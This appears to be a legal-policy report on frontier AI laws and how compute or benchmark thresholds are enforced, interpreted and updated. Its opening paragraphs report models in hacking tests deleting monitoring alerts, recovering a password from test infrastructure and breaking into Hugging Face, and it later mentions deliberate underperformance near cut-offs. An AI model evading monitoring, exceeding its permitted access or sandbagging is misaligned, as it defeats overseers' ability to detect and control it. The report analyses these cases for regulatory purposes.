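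Two incidents during OpenAI's Cyber Range tests are harder to classify. In an exercise on evading detection, the model found a key in a log, used it to enter the monitoring system and deleted the alerts it had set off. OpenAI had designed the exercise to elicit evasion, though not by this route. In an exercise on faulty encryption, the model intercepted traffic to a logging service that was part of the test's own infrastructure and recovered a password from it. OpenAI hadn't designed the exercise to elicit that attack. Probably neither incident was reportable, since the model was hacking simulated networks as instructed and OpenAI doesn't describe it as trying to deceive the company. But they show that a test can produce behavior it wasn't designed to elicit.

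In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. Whether the exclusion covers this depends on what "such behavior" refers to. On a broad reading, the exclusion applies because the testers wanted the models to hack and the break-in happened in the context of that evaluation. On a narrow reading, it does not apply, because "such behavior" means deceiving the developer to subvert its controls, which a test of hacking skill is not designed to elicit. The narrow reading follows the grammar more closely. It also better serves the exclusion's purpose, because testers need no protection from having to report an attack on a company that never agreed to take part.

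Even if the exclusion did not apply, a regulator arguing that the breach was reportable as deception would still have to show that the models deceived OpenAI. Breaking out of a test environment is not deception if the models did nothing to hide it. False log entries or a disguised connection would be better evidence. The regulator would also have to show that the deception demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk, which requires judging what the same models could do to a hospital network or a power company. The federal bill's loss-of-control clause, which has no exclusion for evaluations, is a simpler route.

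The breach may also be evidence about whether OpenAI's models crossed its own threshold. Calvin and Johnston told Fortune (2026) that the models appeared to meet the framework's definition of Critical cyber capability. One version of that definition covers a model that can devise and execute novel attack strategies "against hardened targets given only a high level desired goal". OpenAI could dispute that Hugging Face was a hardened target or that the strategy was novel. It could not easily rely on a low benchmark score, because a successful attack on a real company is better evidence of what a model can do than a failed attack on a simulated one.

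## How American courts could decide a dispute over a threshold

California, New York and Illinois leave nearly all enforcement of their frontier AI laws to the state attorney general, who can seek penalties only from large frontier developers. The table follows AGORA's copy of SB 53 for California and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* for New York. For Illinois, it follows two law firms' accounts of the act, Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) and McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, which was published before the governor signed the act.

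| Law | Who can seek penalties | Maximum penalty | Grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Attorney General only | $1 million per violation | Missing or inadequate document, false or misleading statement, unreported incident, breach of the company's own framework |
| New York RAISE Act | Attorney General; no private suits | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | Same as California |
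| Illinois SB 315 | Attorney General only | Same as New York | Same as California, plus a missed audit |

SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not specify how to count violations. If a court counted each release as one violation, a company that broke its framework with three releases would face at most $3 million in penalties in California and $7 million in New York. Both legislatures had considered higher maximum penalties. The California State Assembly's analysts recorded a cut in California's maximum from $10 million to $1 million, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* describes cuts in New York's maximums from $10 million and $30 million. A single $1 million penalty is less than 0.2 percent of a large developer's annual revenue, so a public finding that the company broke its safety promises may cost it more than the fine.

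To win a penalty under California's SB 53, the Attorney General would have to prove that the company meets both the compute and revenue thresholds and that it committed one of the listed breaches. The law sets no special standard of proof for penalties, so the ordinary civil standard presumably applies, and the Attorney General must show that the state's account is more likely than not to be true. New York's law also requires that the model be developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York.

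A company could contest its status without disputing the operation count. A frontier model must be a "foundation model", and one requirement for that is that its developer designed it "for generality of output". The developer of a very large model built only for coding could argue that it doesn't qualify, much as xAI argued that its framework didn't apply to a coding model.

The California and New York laws both excuse a false or misleading statement if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances. Neither has a similar exception for a company that violates its own framework. A company that honestly misread its framework might therefore avoid a penalty for claiming to comply with it, but not for failing to comply. This distinction would matter in a case like the complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex.

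California also lets some employees sue. A frontier developer may not retaliate against an employee responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents who reports a suspected violation with reasonable cause. The employee has to show that the report more likely than not contributed to the retaliation. The developer then has to prove by clear and convincing evidence, a stricter standard, that it would have acted the same way without the report. If a company dismissed a tester for reporting that a model had crossed its virology threshold, the court would ask whether the tester had reasonable cause to believe that the company had violated the act. It could rule on the case without determining whether the model had crossed the threshold.

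No court ruling on a frontier AI threshold has been confirmed in California, New York or Illinois, though one may exist. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, while the New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027. An early case might not address the threshold. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* describes a White House order that seeks to limit state AI laws through Justice Department lawsuits, and such a suit could be decided on whether a state may regulate these companies at all.

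### Interpreting a benchmark clause

The three state definitions rely on compute, so a court applying them would say little about benchmarks. A hypothetical benchmark definition, loosely based on the May 2024 version of SB 1047, covers any model with "performance similar to" that of a reference model, Hazel, on "commonly used" benchmarks. Hazel scores 80, 70 and 60 on three popular tests, and a new model, Maple, scores 78, 71 and 52.

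A court would begin with the ordinary meaning of the words. "Similar" does not mean equal, so Maple could qualify even though it averages 67 and Hazel averages 70. Maple's developer would point to the eight-point gap on the third test and argue that similar performance on "benchmarks" means similar performance on each of them. The state would answer that the clause means overall performance. Both readings are plausible, and expert witnesses could help the judge choose. If repeated runs of the same model usually differ by two points, for example, an expert could call scores of 78 and 80 indistinguishable, but not scores of 52 and 60.

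Which benchmarks are "commonly used" is a question of fact about what developers and researchers actually use. A court would also have to choose a date, because a benchmark that everyone used when the legislature passed the law may be obsolete when a company trains its model. The clause's purpose favors current benchmarks, since the drafters of SB 1047 wanted it to keep up with better algorithms, and a list fixed in 2024 would defeat that aim. The developer's best reply is that it needs to know the list before it spends money on training.

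SB 53 requires courts to construe it "liberally" to achieve its purposes, which could decide a close case. If the Hazel clause came with the same instruction, a judge who found the two readings of "similar" equally good would probably choose the one that covers Maple. The instruction helps only where the wording is open to interpretation, and a compute figure leaves almost no room for interpretation.

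### Fair notice and vagueness

Maple's developer could also argue that the clause is too vague to enforce. Constitutional due process requires a law to be clear enough to let people know what it requires and to prevent arbitrary enforcement. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Supreme Court explained that civil rules for businesses may be less precise than criminal laws, partly because businesses can be expected to study the rules before acting. It also held that a company whose conduct a law clearly covers cannot challenge the law on the ground that it is vague for others.

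That would defeat a challenge from the developer of a model that beats Hazel on every popular benchmark. Maple's developer has a better case, because it could not have known which benchmarks the state would pick, which harness it would use or how close the scores must be to count as similar. An attorney general could choose tests where Maple does well and ignore tests where a rival does well. The state would reply that the clause names a real model, so a developer can run both models side by side and ask a lawyer about the result.

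A court would probably uphold the clause and address the unfairness in the individual case, for instance by refusing to penalize conduct from before any official had explained how to measure similarity. Vagueness rulings depend heavily on the facts, however, so a court could decide otherwise. *Defining “Frontier AI”* (Van Arsdale and Frazier, 2023) describes an agency's job as setting out what Congress regulates in terms concrete enough to give the affected companies notice. A regulation that named the benchmarks, the harness and the permitted gap would give that notice and remove much of the problem.

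The vagueness argument is much weaker against the definitions now in force. "Greater than 10^26" is about as clear as a legal threshold can be, and a developer could dispute only marginal questions, such as whether synthetic data generation counts. The argument is also harder to make for a company accused of breaking its own framework, because the company wrote the unclear words. A judge might borrow the contract-law rule of interpreting an ambiguous clause against the party that drafted it. This is speculation by analogy, but such a ruling would give companies a strong reason to write their frameworks clearly.

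### What changed after Loper Bright

If an agency has defined "similar" in a regulation, a court must also decide how much weight to give the agency's view. Under the *Chevron* doctrine, named after a 1984 case, federal courts had to accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that doctrine in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), so an agency's interpretation now prevails only to the extent that it persuades the judges.

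A dispute over electric motors, which *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* uses as an example, shows the difference. The Energy Policy and Conservation Act authorizes the Department of Energy to set efficiency standards for "small electric motors". The act defines the term, but not in enough detail to settle every case. In 2010 the department issued a rule that applied the term to motors of 0.25 to 3 horsepower. The National Electrical Manufacturers Association, a trade group, sued. It argued that motors of 1 to 3 horsepower were too powerful to be small and that the department therefore had no authority over them.

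The court ruled for the department in 2011. It found that the act was ambiguous about motors of 1 to 3 horsepower and that the department's definition was reasonable. Under *Chevron* that was enough, so the judges did not need to decide whether the manufacturers had the better reading.

Today a court might have to choose between the department's definition and the manufacturers'. The department could still argue that Congress implicitly authorized it to define the term by telling it to set standards and testing requirements, but this argument would be less likely to succeed than the old one. If it failed, the court would choose the definition more faithful to the statute. The department could still win, but it would have to show more than that its definition was reasonable.

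A federal version of the Hazel clause would produce the same kind of case. Suppose the Department of Commerce issues a rule under which a model is "similar" if its average on three named benchmarks is within five points of Hazel's. Maple is three points behind, so the rule covers it. Its developer sues, arguing that two models are similar only if no test shows a measurable difference. Before 2024, Commerce would very likely have won, because "similar" is ambiguous and five points is a reasonable choice. Now the judge would have to decide what "similar" means, and Commerce's technical expertise could only help persuade the judge that its reading is right.

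Justice Elena Kagan warned in her *Loper Bright* dissent that courts would "play a commanding role" in questions such as which rules constrain AI development. *Legal Considerations* regards this as somewhat overstated, because Congress can still expressly tell an agency to define a term. Van Arsdale and Frazier cite a pesticide law that defines "pest" to include any organism that the head of the Environmental Protection Agency declares to be one. If the Hazel clause covered any model whose performance "the Secretary determines by rule to be similar", the developer could argue that the Secretary had exceeded that power or used it unreasonably, but it could not simply argue that its own definition was better.

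Express authority can also be too narrow. If Congress authorized an agency only to update a compute threshold, the agency might not be able to switch to benchmarks when a technical breakthrough made compute a poor guide. If Congress gave no express authority, the risk of being sued might itself make an agency more cautious.

*Loper Bright* governs how federal courts review federal agencies, while state courts follow their own rules on deference. A California court would have little to defer to, because the Department of Technology can only recommend changes to SB 53's definitions and the Attorney General's reading would be one litigant's argument. In New York, the RAISE Act gives rulemaking power to a new office within the Department of Financial Services (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). A court there may have to decide how much weight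 to give that office's rules.

### Delegation and major questions

Giving an agency express authority raises a separate constitutional question, because Congress may not hand over its power to make laws. Under the current test, which is easy to satisfy, a statute must contain an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. The Supreme Court has accepted an instruction as general as to be "generally fair and equitable", and it has struck down statutes on this ground in only two decisions, both from 1935.

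The Hazel clause would pass comfortably. It specifies what the agency must compare, which model to compare it with, and what kind of test to use. A statute that covered "any model the Secretary considers advanced" would be more vulnerable to challenge, particularly if classification imposed heavy duties, since Congress must give more guidance when it delegates more power.

Some commentators expected the Court to tighten the test along the lines of Justice Neil Gorsuch's dissent in *Gundy v. United States* (2019), under which Congress must make the policy decisions and agencies may only fill in details. The Court declined to do so in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) and upheld a telephone subsidy program under the existing test. Even under Gorsuch's approach, a five-point gap looks like a detail, but the choice of Hazel as the reference model looks more like policy because it determines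 how many companies the law covers. A cautious Congress would therefore name the reference model in the statute or state how the agency must choose one.

The phrase "commonly used" could also let regulated companies influence whom the law covers, because developers largely decide which benchmarks are common and could abandon a test on which their models score too high. A challenger could call this delegation to private parties. The agency would have a good answer if it made the final selection of benchmarks itself.

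Under the major questions doctrine, as Van Arsdale and Frazier explain, a court will reject an agency's claim to authority over a matter of great economic or political significance unless Congress clearly granted that authority. They think that defining "frontier AI" could in some contexts qualify as a major question. How much the doctrine matters would depend on how the agency used the clause. Deciding that a model with a score three points from Hazel's is "similar" would hardly be a major question. If Commerce decided that models 40 points behind Hazel were also "similar", and so extended the law from a handful of developers to thousands of companies, a court would look for much clearer permission from Congress. An agency that claimed an old consumer protection statute let it license AI models would have the weakest case.

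These doctrines limit federal agencies, so they would not help a company that the California Attorney General accused of breaking its own framework. The legislature wrote the 10^26 threshold, the company wrote the capability thresholds, and no agency defined either.

### When a legal status depends on an IQ score

Courts already use test scores to help decide a person's legal status. In *Atkins v. Virginia* (2002), the Supreme Court barred the execution of people with intellectual disability and left the states to decide how to enforce the rule. Alabama requires a defendant to prove that they have an IQ of 70 or below and significant deficits in everyday functioning, and that both appeared before age 18.

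Florida's courts would not consider other evidence of intellectual disability unless a defendant had an IQ score of 70 or below. Freddie Lee Hall had seven valid scores between 71 and 80. The US Supreme Court ruled for him in *Hall v. Florida* (2014) because Florida had treated the score as conclusive when experts would have looked at other evidence, and because it had ignored the score's imprecision. The opinions in the Court's *Hamm v. Smith* (2026) quote these reasons at length.

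Psychologists express that imprecision as a standard error of measurement, which estimates how far a score may be from a person's "true" IQ, meaning the average the person would get over many independent tests. With a standard error of 3, a score of 74 gives a 68 percent confidence interval of 71 to 77 and a 95 percent interval of 68 to 80. Only the wider interval includes 70. As Justice Samuel Alito later pointed out, the Court did not specify in *Hall* which level of confidence courts must use, so that choice can decide whether a defendant may present more evidence.

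In *Moore v. Texas* (2017), the Supreme Court held that doubts about one person's performance on a test cannot narrow the test's error range. Bobby Moore had an IQ score of 74, with an error range of 69 to 79. The Texas court had discounted the lower part of that range because he might have been depressed during the test and because, facing execution, he had a reason to score badly.

The defendant in *Hamm v. Smith*, Joseph Smith, had taken five tests and scored 75, 74, 72, 78 and 74. The trial court called his a close case, also considered his everyday functioning, and found him intellectually disabled. The Supreme Court agreed to decide whether and how courts may consider the cumulative effect of several scores, but on 21 May 2026 it dismissed the case as "improvidently granted", meaning that it should not have taken it. News From The States' *U.S. Supreme Court upholds ruling sparing Alabama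 death row inmate from execution* (2026) reports that the vote was 5–4 and left in place the ruling that Smith is ineligible for execution. The Court gave no reasons, and the Congressional Research Service's *The Cruel and Unusual Punishments Clause’s Ban on Executing the Intellectually Disabled* treats the question of multiple scores as unresolved.

In a separate opinion, Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed with the dismissal because nobody had properly argued the question in the lower courts. None of the experts, including Alabama's, had combined Smith's scores by a formula. Sotomayor defended the trial court's "holistic" method, in which the judge weighs all the scores and their error ranges together with expert testimony and other evidence.

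Alito's dissent listed three acceptable ways to estimate a true IQ from several scores. Experts can calculate a composite score, which usually has a smaller error than any single test. If they lack the data for that, they can take the median, as long as the 95 percent intervals overlap. Experts can also judge informally where the scores cluster. Alito rejected relying on the bottom of the range around the lowest score. For Smith, that figure was 69, while the median of his scores is 74 and their average is 74.6.

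### Where the IQ analogy holds for AI models

Neither *Hall* nor *Hamm* binds a court in a case about AI, so applying them to model evaluations is inference. The resemblance is closest where a law treats a score as evidence of something else. The Supreme Court wrote in *Hall* that intellectual disability is "a condition, not a number", and a capability is not a number either. If a law covered models able to give expert-level help with weapons, a court could reasonably follow the reasoning in *Hall* by allowing for error in a benchmark score near the cut-off and considering other evidence, such as laboratory trials or records of real use.

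The reasoning does not apply to a law that makes the number itself the test. In California, a model trained with 1.1 × 10^26 operations is a frontier model whatever it can do. Measurement error could still matter if an outsider had only estimated the figure, but evidence that the model was harmless would not matter. Even for IQ, Alito read *Hall* as permitting a cut-off of 70, as long as courts allow for error when they apply it.

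Courts' approach to multiple scores would apply well to AI, because a model may also have several results, from its developer, a regulator and an independent laboratory. Suppose a law covers models that score 76 or more on a virology test, and five testers report the same scores that Smith received. The law covers the model if the court uses the highest score, but not if it uses the median or the average. If the statute doesn't specify a method, the choice is left to expert witnesses and the judge. Appeals courts would seldom reverse the result, since they overturn a trial court's findings of fact only for clear error. Two trial courts could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model and both be upheld.

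Alito's dissent also supports giving high scores more weight. He cited research suggesting that a person's higher IQ scores are more informative, because tiredness, anxiety and lack of cooperation reduce a score, while little can inflate it. Weak elicitation lowers a model's score in the same way. But a model can also score too high if its training data included the questions or if it gains access to the answer key, and the latter has no close equivalent in IQ testing. Experts disagree even about how to interpret people's scores, and a professional association told the Court that when all of a person's scores lie far below the average of 100, the true score is likely to be lower still.

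The Court noted in *Hall* that a flawed test, or one that examiners give in a consistently flawed way, can produce the same wrong score repeatedly. This warning applies with more force to AI, because a laboratory can run a model on a benchmark a thousand times and shrink the random error almost to nothing, which nobody can do with a person. If the harness cuts off the model's answers too early, all thousand results will be wrong in the same direction, and a court that looked only at the narrow confidence interval would be overconfident in the score.

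The analogy is weakest on who should benefit from doubt. *Hall* and *Moore* apply the Eighth Amendment's ban on cruel and unusual punishments, and the Court wanted to avoid an unacceptable risk of executing someone with an intellectual disability. A company facing extra paperwork or a $1 million fine has no comparable claim. If a wrongly exempted model could contribute to mass casualties, a legislature might sensibly resolve doubt in favor of coverage. For the same reason, *Moore* is a poor guide to deliberate underperformance. Moore and a developer near a cut-off both have a motive to score low, but the Eighth Amendment does not stop a court from considering the developer's motive.

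A court would still have to distinguish proof that a model had crossed a threshold from proof that it might have. Justice Clarence Thomas objected that the appeals court in Smith's case had found only that his IQ "could be" 70 or lower, when Smith had to prove that it was. An attorney general would face the same objection after proving only that a company "could not rule out" that its model had crossed a threshold. Whether that proof was enough would depend on the company's framework. If the company had promised safeguards whenever it could not rule out that a model had crossed the threshold, the doubt would be enough to require them.

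### Emissions limits and the tests behind them

Disputes under the Clean Air Act deal with a mismatch between the method used to set a limit and the method used to check compliance, whereas IQ cases deal with error in a score. In *Portland Cement Association v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), cement makers challenged the Environmental Protection Agency's emission limits for new plants. The federal appeals court in Washington sent the limits back to the agency, partly because it had not disclosed its test results and procedures in time for the companies to criticize them. The court also warned that a significant difference between the techniques used to set a standard and those used to determine compliance would raise serious questions about the standard's validity.

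By analogy, an agency enforcing the Hazel clause should test Maple the way it tested Hazel. If Hazel scored 80 with a plain harness and Maple scored 78 with a search engine and ten attempts per question, the scores would not show that the two models perform similarly. The agency should also publish Hazel's harness, settings and raw results so that Maple's developer can check them. Secret test questions make this harder, but the agency could disclose its methods and sample questions and keep the rest confidential.

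*Portland Cement* would help less against a threshold that a legislature wrote itself, because the case concerned an agency's rule, and agencies must explain their decisions in ways that legislatures need not. It would also be of little use to a company that chose both its threshold and its test, because the company would be responsible for any mismatch between them.

The EPA's credible evidence rule of 1997 let the agency and others prove a violation of an emission limit with any credible evidence, including data from continuous monitors. For many limits, the official test was a measurement in the smokestack over a few hours under set conditions. Industry groups argued that the rule made the limits stricter, because a plant that passed the official test could exceed the limit at other times. The agency replied that the rule changed only the ways of proving a violation, not the limits. An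 appeals court dismissed the industry's challenge as premature in 1998, without deciding which side was right.

An AI regulator might want the same freedom if a model scored below the cut-off on the official benchmark and then broke into a well-defended company. The regulator could rely on the break-in if the statute covered models with a certain capability, but not if it covered models with a certain score on a named test, because the break-in wouldn't change the score.

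The industry's objection is stronger for AI than it was for smokestacks. A plant emits a fixed amount at a given moment, and a better instrument only measures that amount more accurately. But a model's best known performance can keep rising as testers find better prompts and tools, so a rule that admitted any credible evidence could bring an unchanged model into the class years after its release. Such a rule could also distort the comparison under the Hazel clause. If the state relied on a new technique that raised Maple's average to 74, the developer would be entitled to ask what Hazel scores with the same technique.

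## Who may change a threshold, and how quickly

Only the legislature, or an official to whom it has given the power, can replace a threshold that no longer suits current models. A court can only interpret the existing one. Changing a threshold takes anywhere from a few months to several years, depending on the procedure, while some of the hardest AI benchmarks now stop being useful after little more than a year.

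### How long a test lasts

The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's hardest set of mathematics problems, was about 5 percent in July 2025, and Epoch declared the tier saturated in September 2026. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games, the best score rose from 0.5 percent in March 2026 to 62.7 percent in September on the harness ARC Prize uses to compare companies.

A threshold can remain valid even when scores rise quickly. A law that covered every model scoring at least 50 percent on ARC-AGI-3 would have covered none in March and at least one in September, which would be the right result if the danger began at 50 percent. The threshold becomes out of date when the score stops tracking the danger, for example because developers have learned to raise scores without improving the underlying ability. Saturation is a bigger problem for a law that compares models with one another,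 because a test can't rank the leading models once they all score near the maximum.

A fixed score can also be too low from the start. The Center for AI Policy (2023), then a new advocacy group in Washington, proposed a federal license for frontier AI, with a score of 70 percent on MMLU, the easier predecessor of MMLU-Pro, as one of several triggers. In an online discussion, its executive director, Thomas Larsen, explained that the group had set the threshold just above the 68.9 percent scored by Llama 2, the best open model at the time. He saw little point in regulating weaker models when anyone could use Llama 2. Another participant replied that dozens of fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 already scored above 70 percent and were "laughably far from threats".

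Larsen accepted that the figure might have to rise before the proposal became law, and the group wanted an expert-led agency to keep the criteria current. One critic predicted that an agency responsible for thousands of harmless models would either obstruct them all or approve them without examining them. Another participant suggested a compute threshold that halved each year. That would need no decision by an official, but it would depend on a guess about how fast training methods improve. TheZvi's *RTFB* quotes a later model bill from the group. The bill initially set the threshold for its "medium-concern" tier at 10^24 operations.

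### The procedures compared

| Procedure | Who decides | What can change | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amending a statute, as SB 53 requires | Legislature and governor | Anything | No fixed time |
| American federal rulemaking | Agency | Whatever the statute allows | Several months to several years, then usually 30 to 60 days |
| EU delegated act | Commission, unless the Parliament or Council objects | Compute threshold, benchmarks and indicators | No deadline to begin; three to six months for objections |
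| SB 1047, final text (vetoed) | State agency | The compute figures only | First change possible from January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act, section 3(f) (bill) | Under Secretary of Commerce | Compute and financial thresholds, upward only | Review at least every two years, then rulemaking, then 180 days |

To change a regulation, an American agency normally publishes a proposal in the Federal Register, takes public comments, responds to them and publishes a final rule. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* puts the time from proposal to final rule at several months to several years. If the rule is economically significant, the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs also reviews it, which typically adds several months. An agency that proposed an ARC-AGI-3 cut-off in March 2026 could easily still have been reading comments in September.

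An agency can move faster by skipping the waiting period, or the entire procedure, for "good cause" if following it would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control agency, waived the normal 30-day wait for a rule barring sales of certain advanced AI chips to China. An agency could make a similar argument if tests showed that models just below a compute threshold could help a novice make a weapon. It would have a weaker argument for replacing a saturated benchmark, because it could have anticipated the problem. Congress can also write a deadline into the statute or shorten the comment period.

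Under Article 97 of the EU's AI Act, the European Parliament and the Council have three months to object to a delegated act adopted under Article 51(3), and either can extend that period by three months. Neither article sets a date for the Commission to begin, and it has reportedly set aside work on the systemic-risk criteria for 2026. The six-monthly updates that Hobbhahn and colleagues propose would fit badly into this procedure, since the objection period would take up half the interval even without an extension.

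The Act's comparison with the most advanced models needs no procedure to update it, because the standard rises as those models improve. The presumption stays at 10^25 operations until the Commission changes it, so the two parts of Article 51 diverge over time.

An earlier version of SB 53 would have let California's Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. Legislators removed that power in response to the bill's opponents, according to the *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53 (September 5, 2025)*. Instead, the Department of Technology must recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether and how to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The Legislature can ignore the advice. The governor signed SB 53 in September, and it took effect the next January. If the Legislature accepted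 a January 2027 recommendation and followed the same calendar, the new definition would apply from January 2028.

Legislatures can move faster than that. New York amended its RAISE Act about three months after the governor signed it, though lawmakers had agreed to the changes beforehand. Maldonado notes in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that the original version covered distilled models, which are smaller models trained on a larger one's outputs. The amendments removed that coverage, which makes efficient small models easier to miss.

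The final text of SB 1047, reproduced in *Legal Considerations*, would have let California's Government Operations Agency set the compute figures from 1 January 2027. The original 10^26 would have stayed in force until the agency adopted a regulation, so a delay would not have left the law without a threshold. Arnold and Bernardo (2025) overlook this power in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, their comments on the report of that name, where they write that the bill's final draft had no updating mechanism apart from an adjustment for inflation.

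However, the agency could not have changed the bill's $100 million cost condition, so lowering the compute threshold would have been nearly useless. If the agency had lowered it to 10^25, a model just above the new threshold would have cost only tens of millions of dollars to train and would still have fallen outside the law.

### A federal threshold that can only rise

Under section 3(f) of the FRONTIER Act, in the July 2026 U.S. House text, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could "increase" the compute, revenue and spending thresholds. At least every two years, the Under Secretary would have to determine whether an increase was warranted and publish the reasons online. Any change would require notice and comment and would take effect no earlier than 180 days after the final rule was published. It would apply only to obligations arising from then on, so a company could not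 use an increase to escape a penalty for an earlier violation.

The power to raise the threshold matters because the number of models above it could grow quickly. Maldonado cites an Epoch AI projection of about 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A threshold that lawmakers meant for a handful of systems would then cover many that are probably ordinary by the standards of the day. But an increase would not apply until about July 2030 if Congress passed the bill in January 2027 and the Under Secretary started the first review two years later and took a year to complete the rule.

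The Under Secretary could raise the threshold but not lower it, even if more efficient training made smaller models dangerous. Suppose that in 2027 a model needs 2 × 10^26 operations before it can give a novice dangerous help with a virus, and that better methods halve this requirement every year. By 2029, 5 × 10^25 operations would be enough. The Under Secretary could publish a finding that the threshold now misses dangerous models, but lowering it would take an act of Congress.

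Allowing only increases seems odd given the bill's criteria. Under those criteria, the Under Secretary must choose the level "best calculated" to include the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and exclude the others, taking account of advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency. Better algorithms are a reason to lower a compute threshold. An agency might argue that the criteria imply a power to lower it, but a court would probably disagree, since the criteria govern how to use a power that the bill limits to increases.

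The 180-day delay also makes little sense for threshold increases. A company that is about to lose its duties needs no time to prepare, so the delay would keep it filing reports for six months after the government had decided that it need not. The delay would suit a power to lower thresholds much better, because companies facing new duties need time to hire staff and write a framework.

Allowing only increases would make the law more predictable. A start-up training models with 5 × 10^25 operations could be certain that no official would extend the law to it, and Congress would keep control over any expansion. But nobody could respond quickly to a dangerous model below the threshold. Whether a state could act instead would depend on how courts interpret the bill's preemption clause.

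Arnold and Bernardo warn that a compute threshold may become too broad and too narrow at the same time, because some models above 10^26 operations may turn out to be harmless while some below it are dangerous. Even an official who could move the threshold in either direction would then face a trade-off, since raising it would exempt more of the dangerous models and lowering it would cover more of the harmless ones.

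Several techniques make this more likely. Besides distillation, Maldonado lists quantization, which stores a model's parameters less precisely, and pruning, which removes some of them. Both produce cheaper models that keep much of the original's behavior. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) points to companies' growing use of "reasoning" while a model answers a question. Adjusting a training threshold cannot account for that computation.

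### What happened to the supercomputer threshold

American export controls on supercomputers ran into the same problem in the 1990s. The Commerce Department required a license to export computers above a certain speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson 2006), a report for Congress, traces the increases in this threshold. The figures in the table from 1996 on are the limits for civilian buyers in the middle-risk group of countries, which included China, Russia and India.

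| Date | Licensing threshold (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| 1996 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The threshold rose almost a thousandfold in ten years, and much of the increase followed the speed of commercial products. The 2002 threshold matched the speed of a popular server with 32 of Intel's new Itanium chips. By 2004 most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, at least 30 times the speed that had defined a high-performance computer in 1992. The increases also greatly reduced the number of exports that officials examined. The government issued 395 computer export licenses in fiscal year 1995 and only 42 in 1997, after the 1996 increase, according to a summary of *Export Controls* by GAO, Congress's audit office.

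Congress tried to slow these changes down. In November 1997 it required exporters to notify the government before shipping any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to the middle-risk countries. The President could raise that notification level only after sending Congress a written justification and waiting six months. When President Clinton announced an increase to 28,000 MTOPS in August 2000, the new licensing level applied immediately, but the notification level did not rise until the following February. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000) added the new licensing level to the regulations in October. Congress later shortened the wait. The amended law, in *50 U.S.C. Chapter 56*, refers to a 60-day period, and the increase of January 2002 took effect about two months after its announcement.

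But by then the measure itself no longer worked. Engineers had learned to link many ordinary computers into a cluster, and MTOPS described only the individual machines. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) found that clusters built from readily available parts had reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the level that required a license. A buyer in a restricted country could assemble a supercomputer without importing one. Government experts and industry representatives told GAO that MTOPS was outdated and invalid as a basis for licensing, partly because it misjudged new processor designs. Supporters answered that an imperfect measure was better than none, and that everyone at least understood this one.

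Officials had known about the weakness for years. A study commissioned by the Commerce and Defense Departments concluded in 1995 that MTOPS was a poor basis for export controls. In January 2001 Clinton favored ending the controls for lack of a meaningful standard, but kept them because the statute required them. The House rejected a repeal in 2003 by 217 to 207.

In December 2005, the countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international export control agreement, adopted a replacement formula based on trillions of weighted calculations per second. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) brought it into American regulations on 24 April 2006, effective the same day. Writing the new measure into law took four months, after ten years spent agreeing to abandon the old one. Critics objected that the formula replaced one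 measure of speed with another. The new threshold also had to be raised, as the Bureau's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary* records for 2016.

Section 3(f) would give the Under Secretary roughly the power that presidents used in the 1990s to raise a threshold without changing what it measures. A distilled model, or one that reasons for a long time, gets around a measure based on a single input, much as a cluster of uncontrolled computers does. The reasons for raising the threshold are less comparable. Export officials often raised it because foreign buyers could already get similar machines elsewhere, which made the control pointless. A safety duty can still be useful when a rival sells an equally dangerous model, because it makes at least one company test and secure its own.

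### Speed, notice and accountability

Arnold and Bernardo think updating may be the most important element of an AI policy. They identify three objections to it: companies cannot plan around sudden changes, agencies may extend a law far beyond what legislators intended, and state agencies may lack the expertise. Their remedies include reviews at predictable intervals, a fixed list of evidence for the agency to consider, public input and a purpose clause that limits future changes. This clause might confine updates to models that are the most advanced in at least one field or that materially increase a named risk. It would guard against the overreach that section 3(f) seems designed to prevent, but still let an official lower the threshold for a dangerous small model. It would also help satisfy the constitutional limits on what Congress can delegate.

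Companies have the strongest case for advance notice when a threshold falls. A large training run can take months, and a developer that planned a model just below the threshold might find halfway through that it had new duties. Increases don't create this problem. A sensible statute could therefore let increases apply at once and require several months' notice of reductions, except in emergencies. An emergency reduction could lapse after, say, a year unless the agency had confirmed it through notice and comment. Developers would face some uncertainty, but the public could comment before the change became permanent.

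Public comment can also improve a threshold. For example, the Center for AI Policy dropped the limit on training data from its 2023 proposal after commenters pointed out that it would cover nearly every recent open language model. An agency that had skipped consultation might have discovered this only after the rule was in force.

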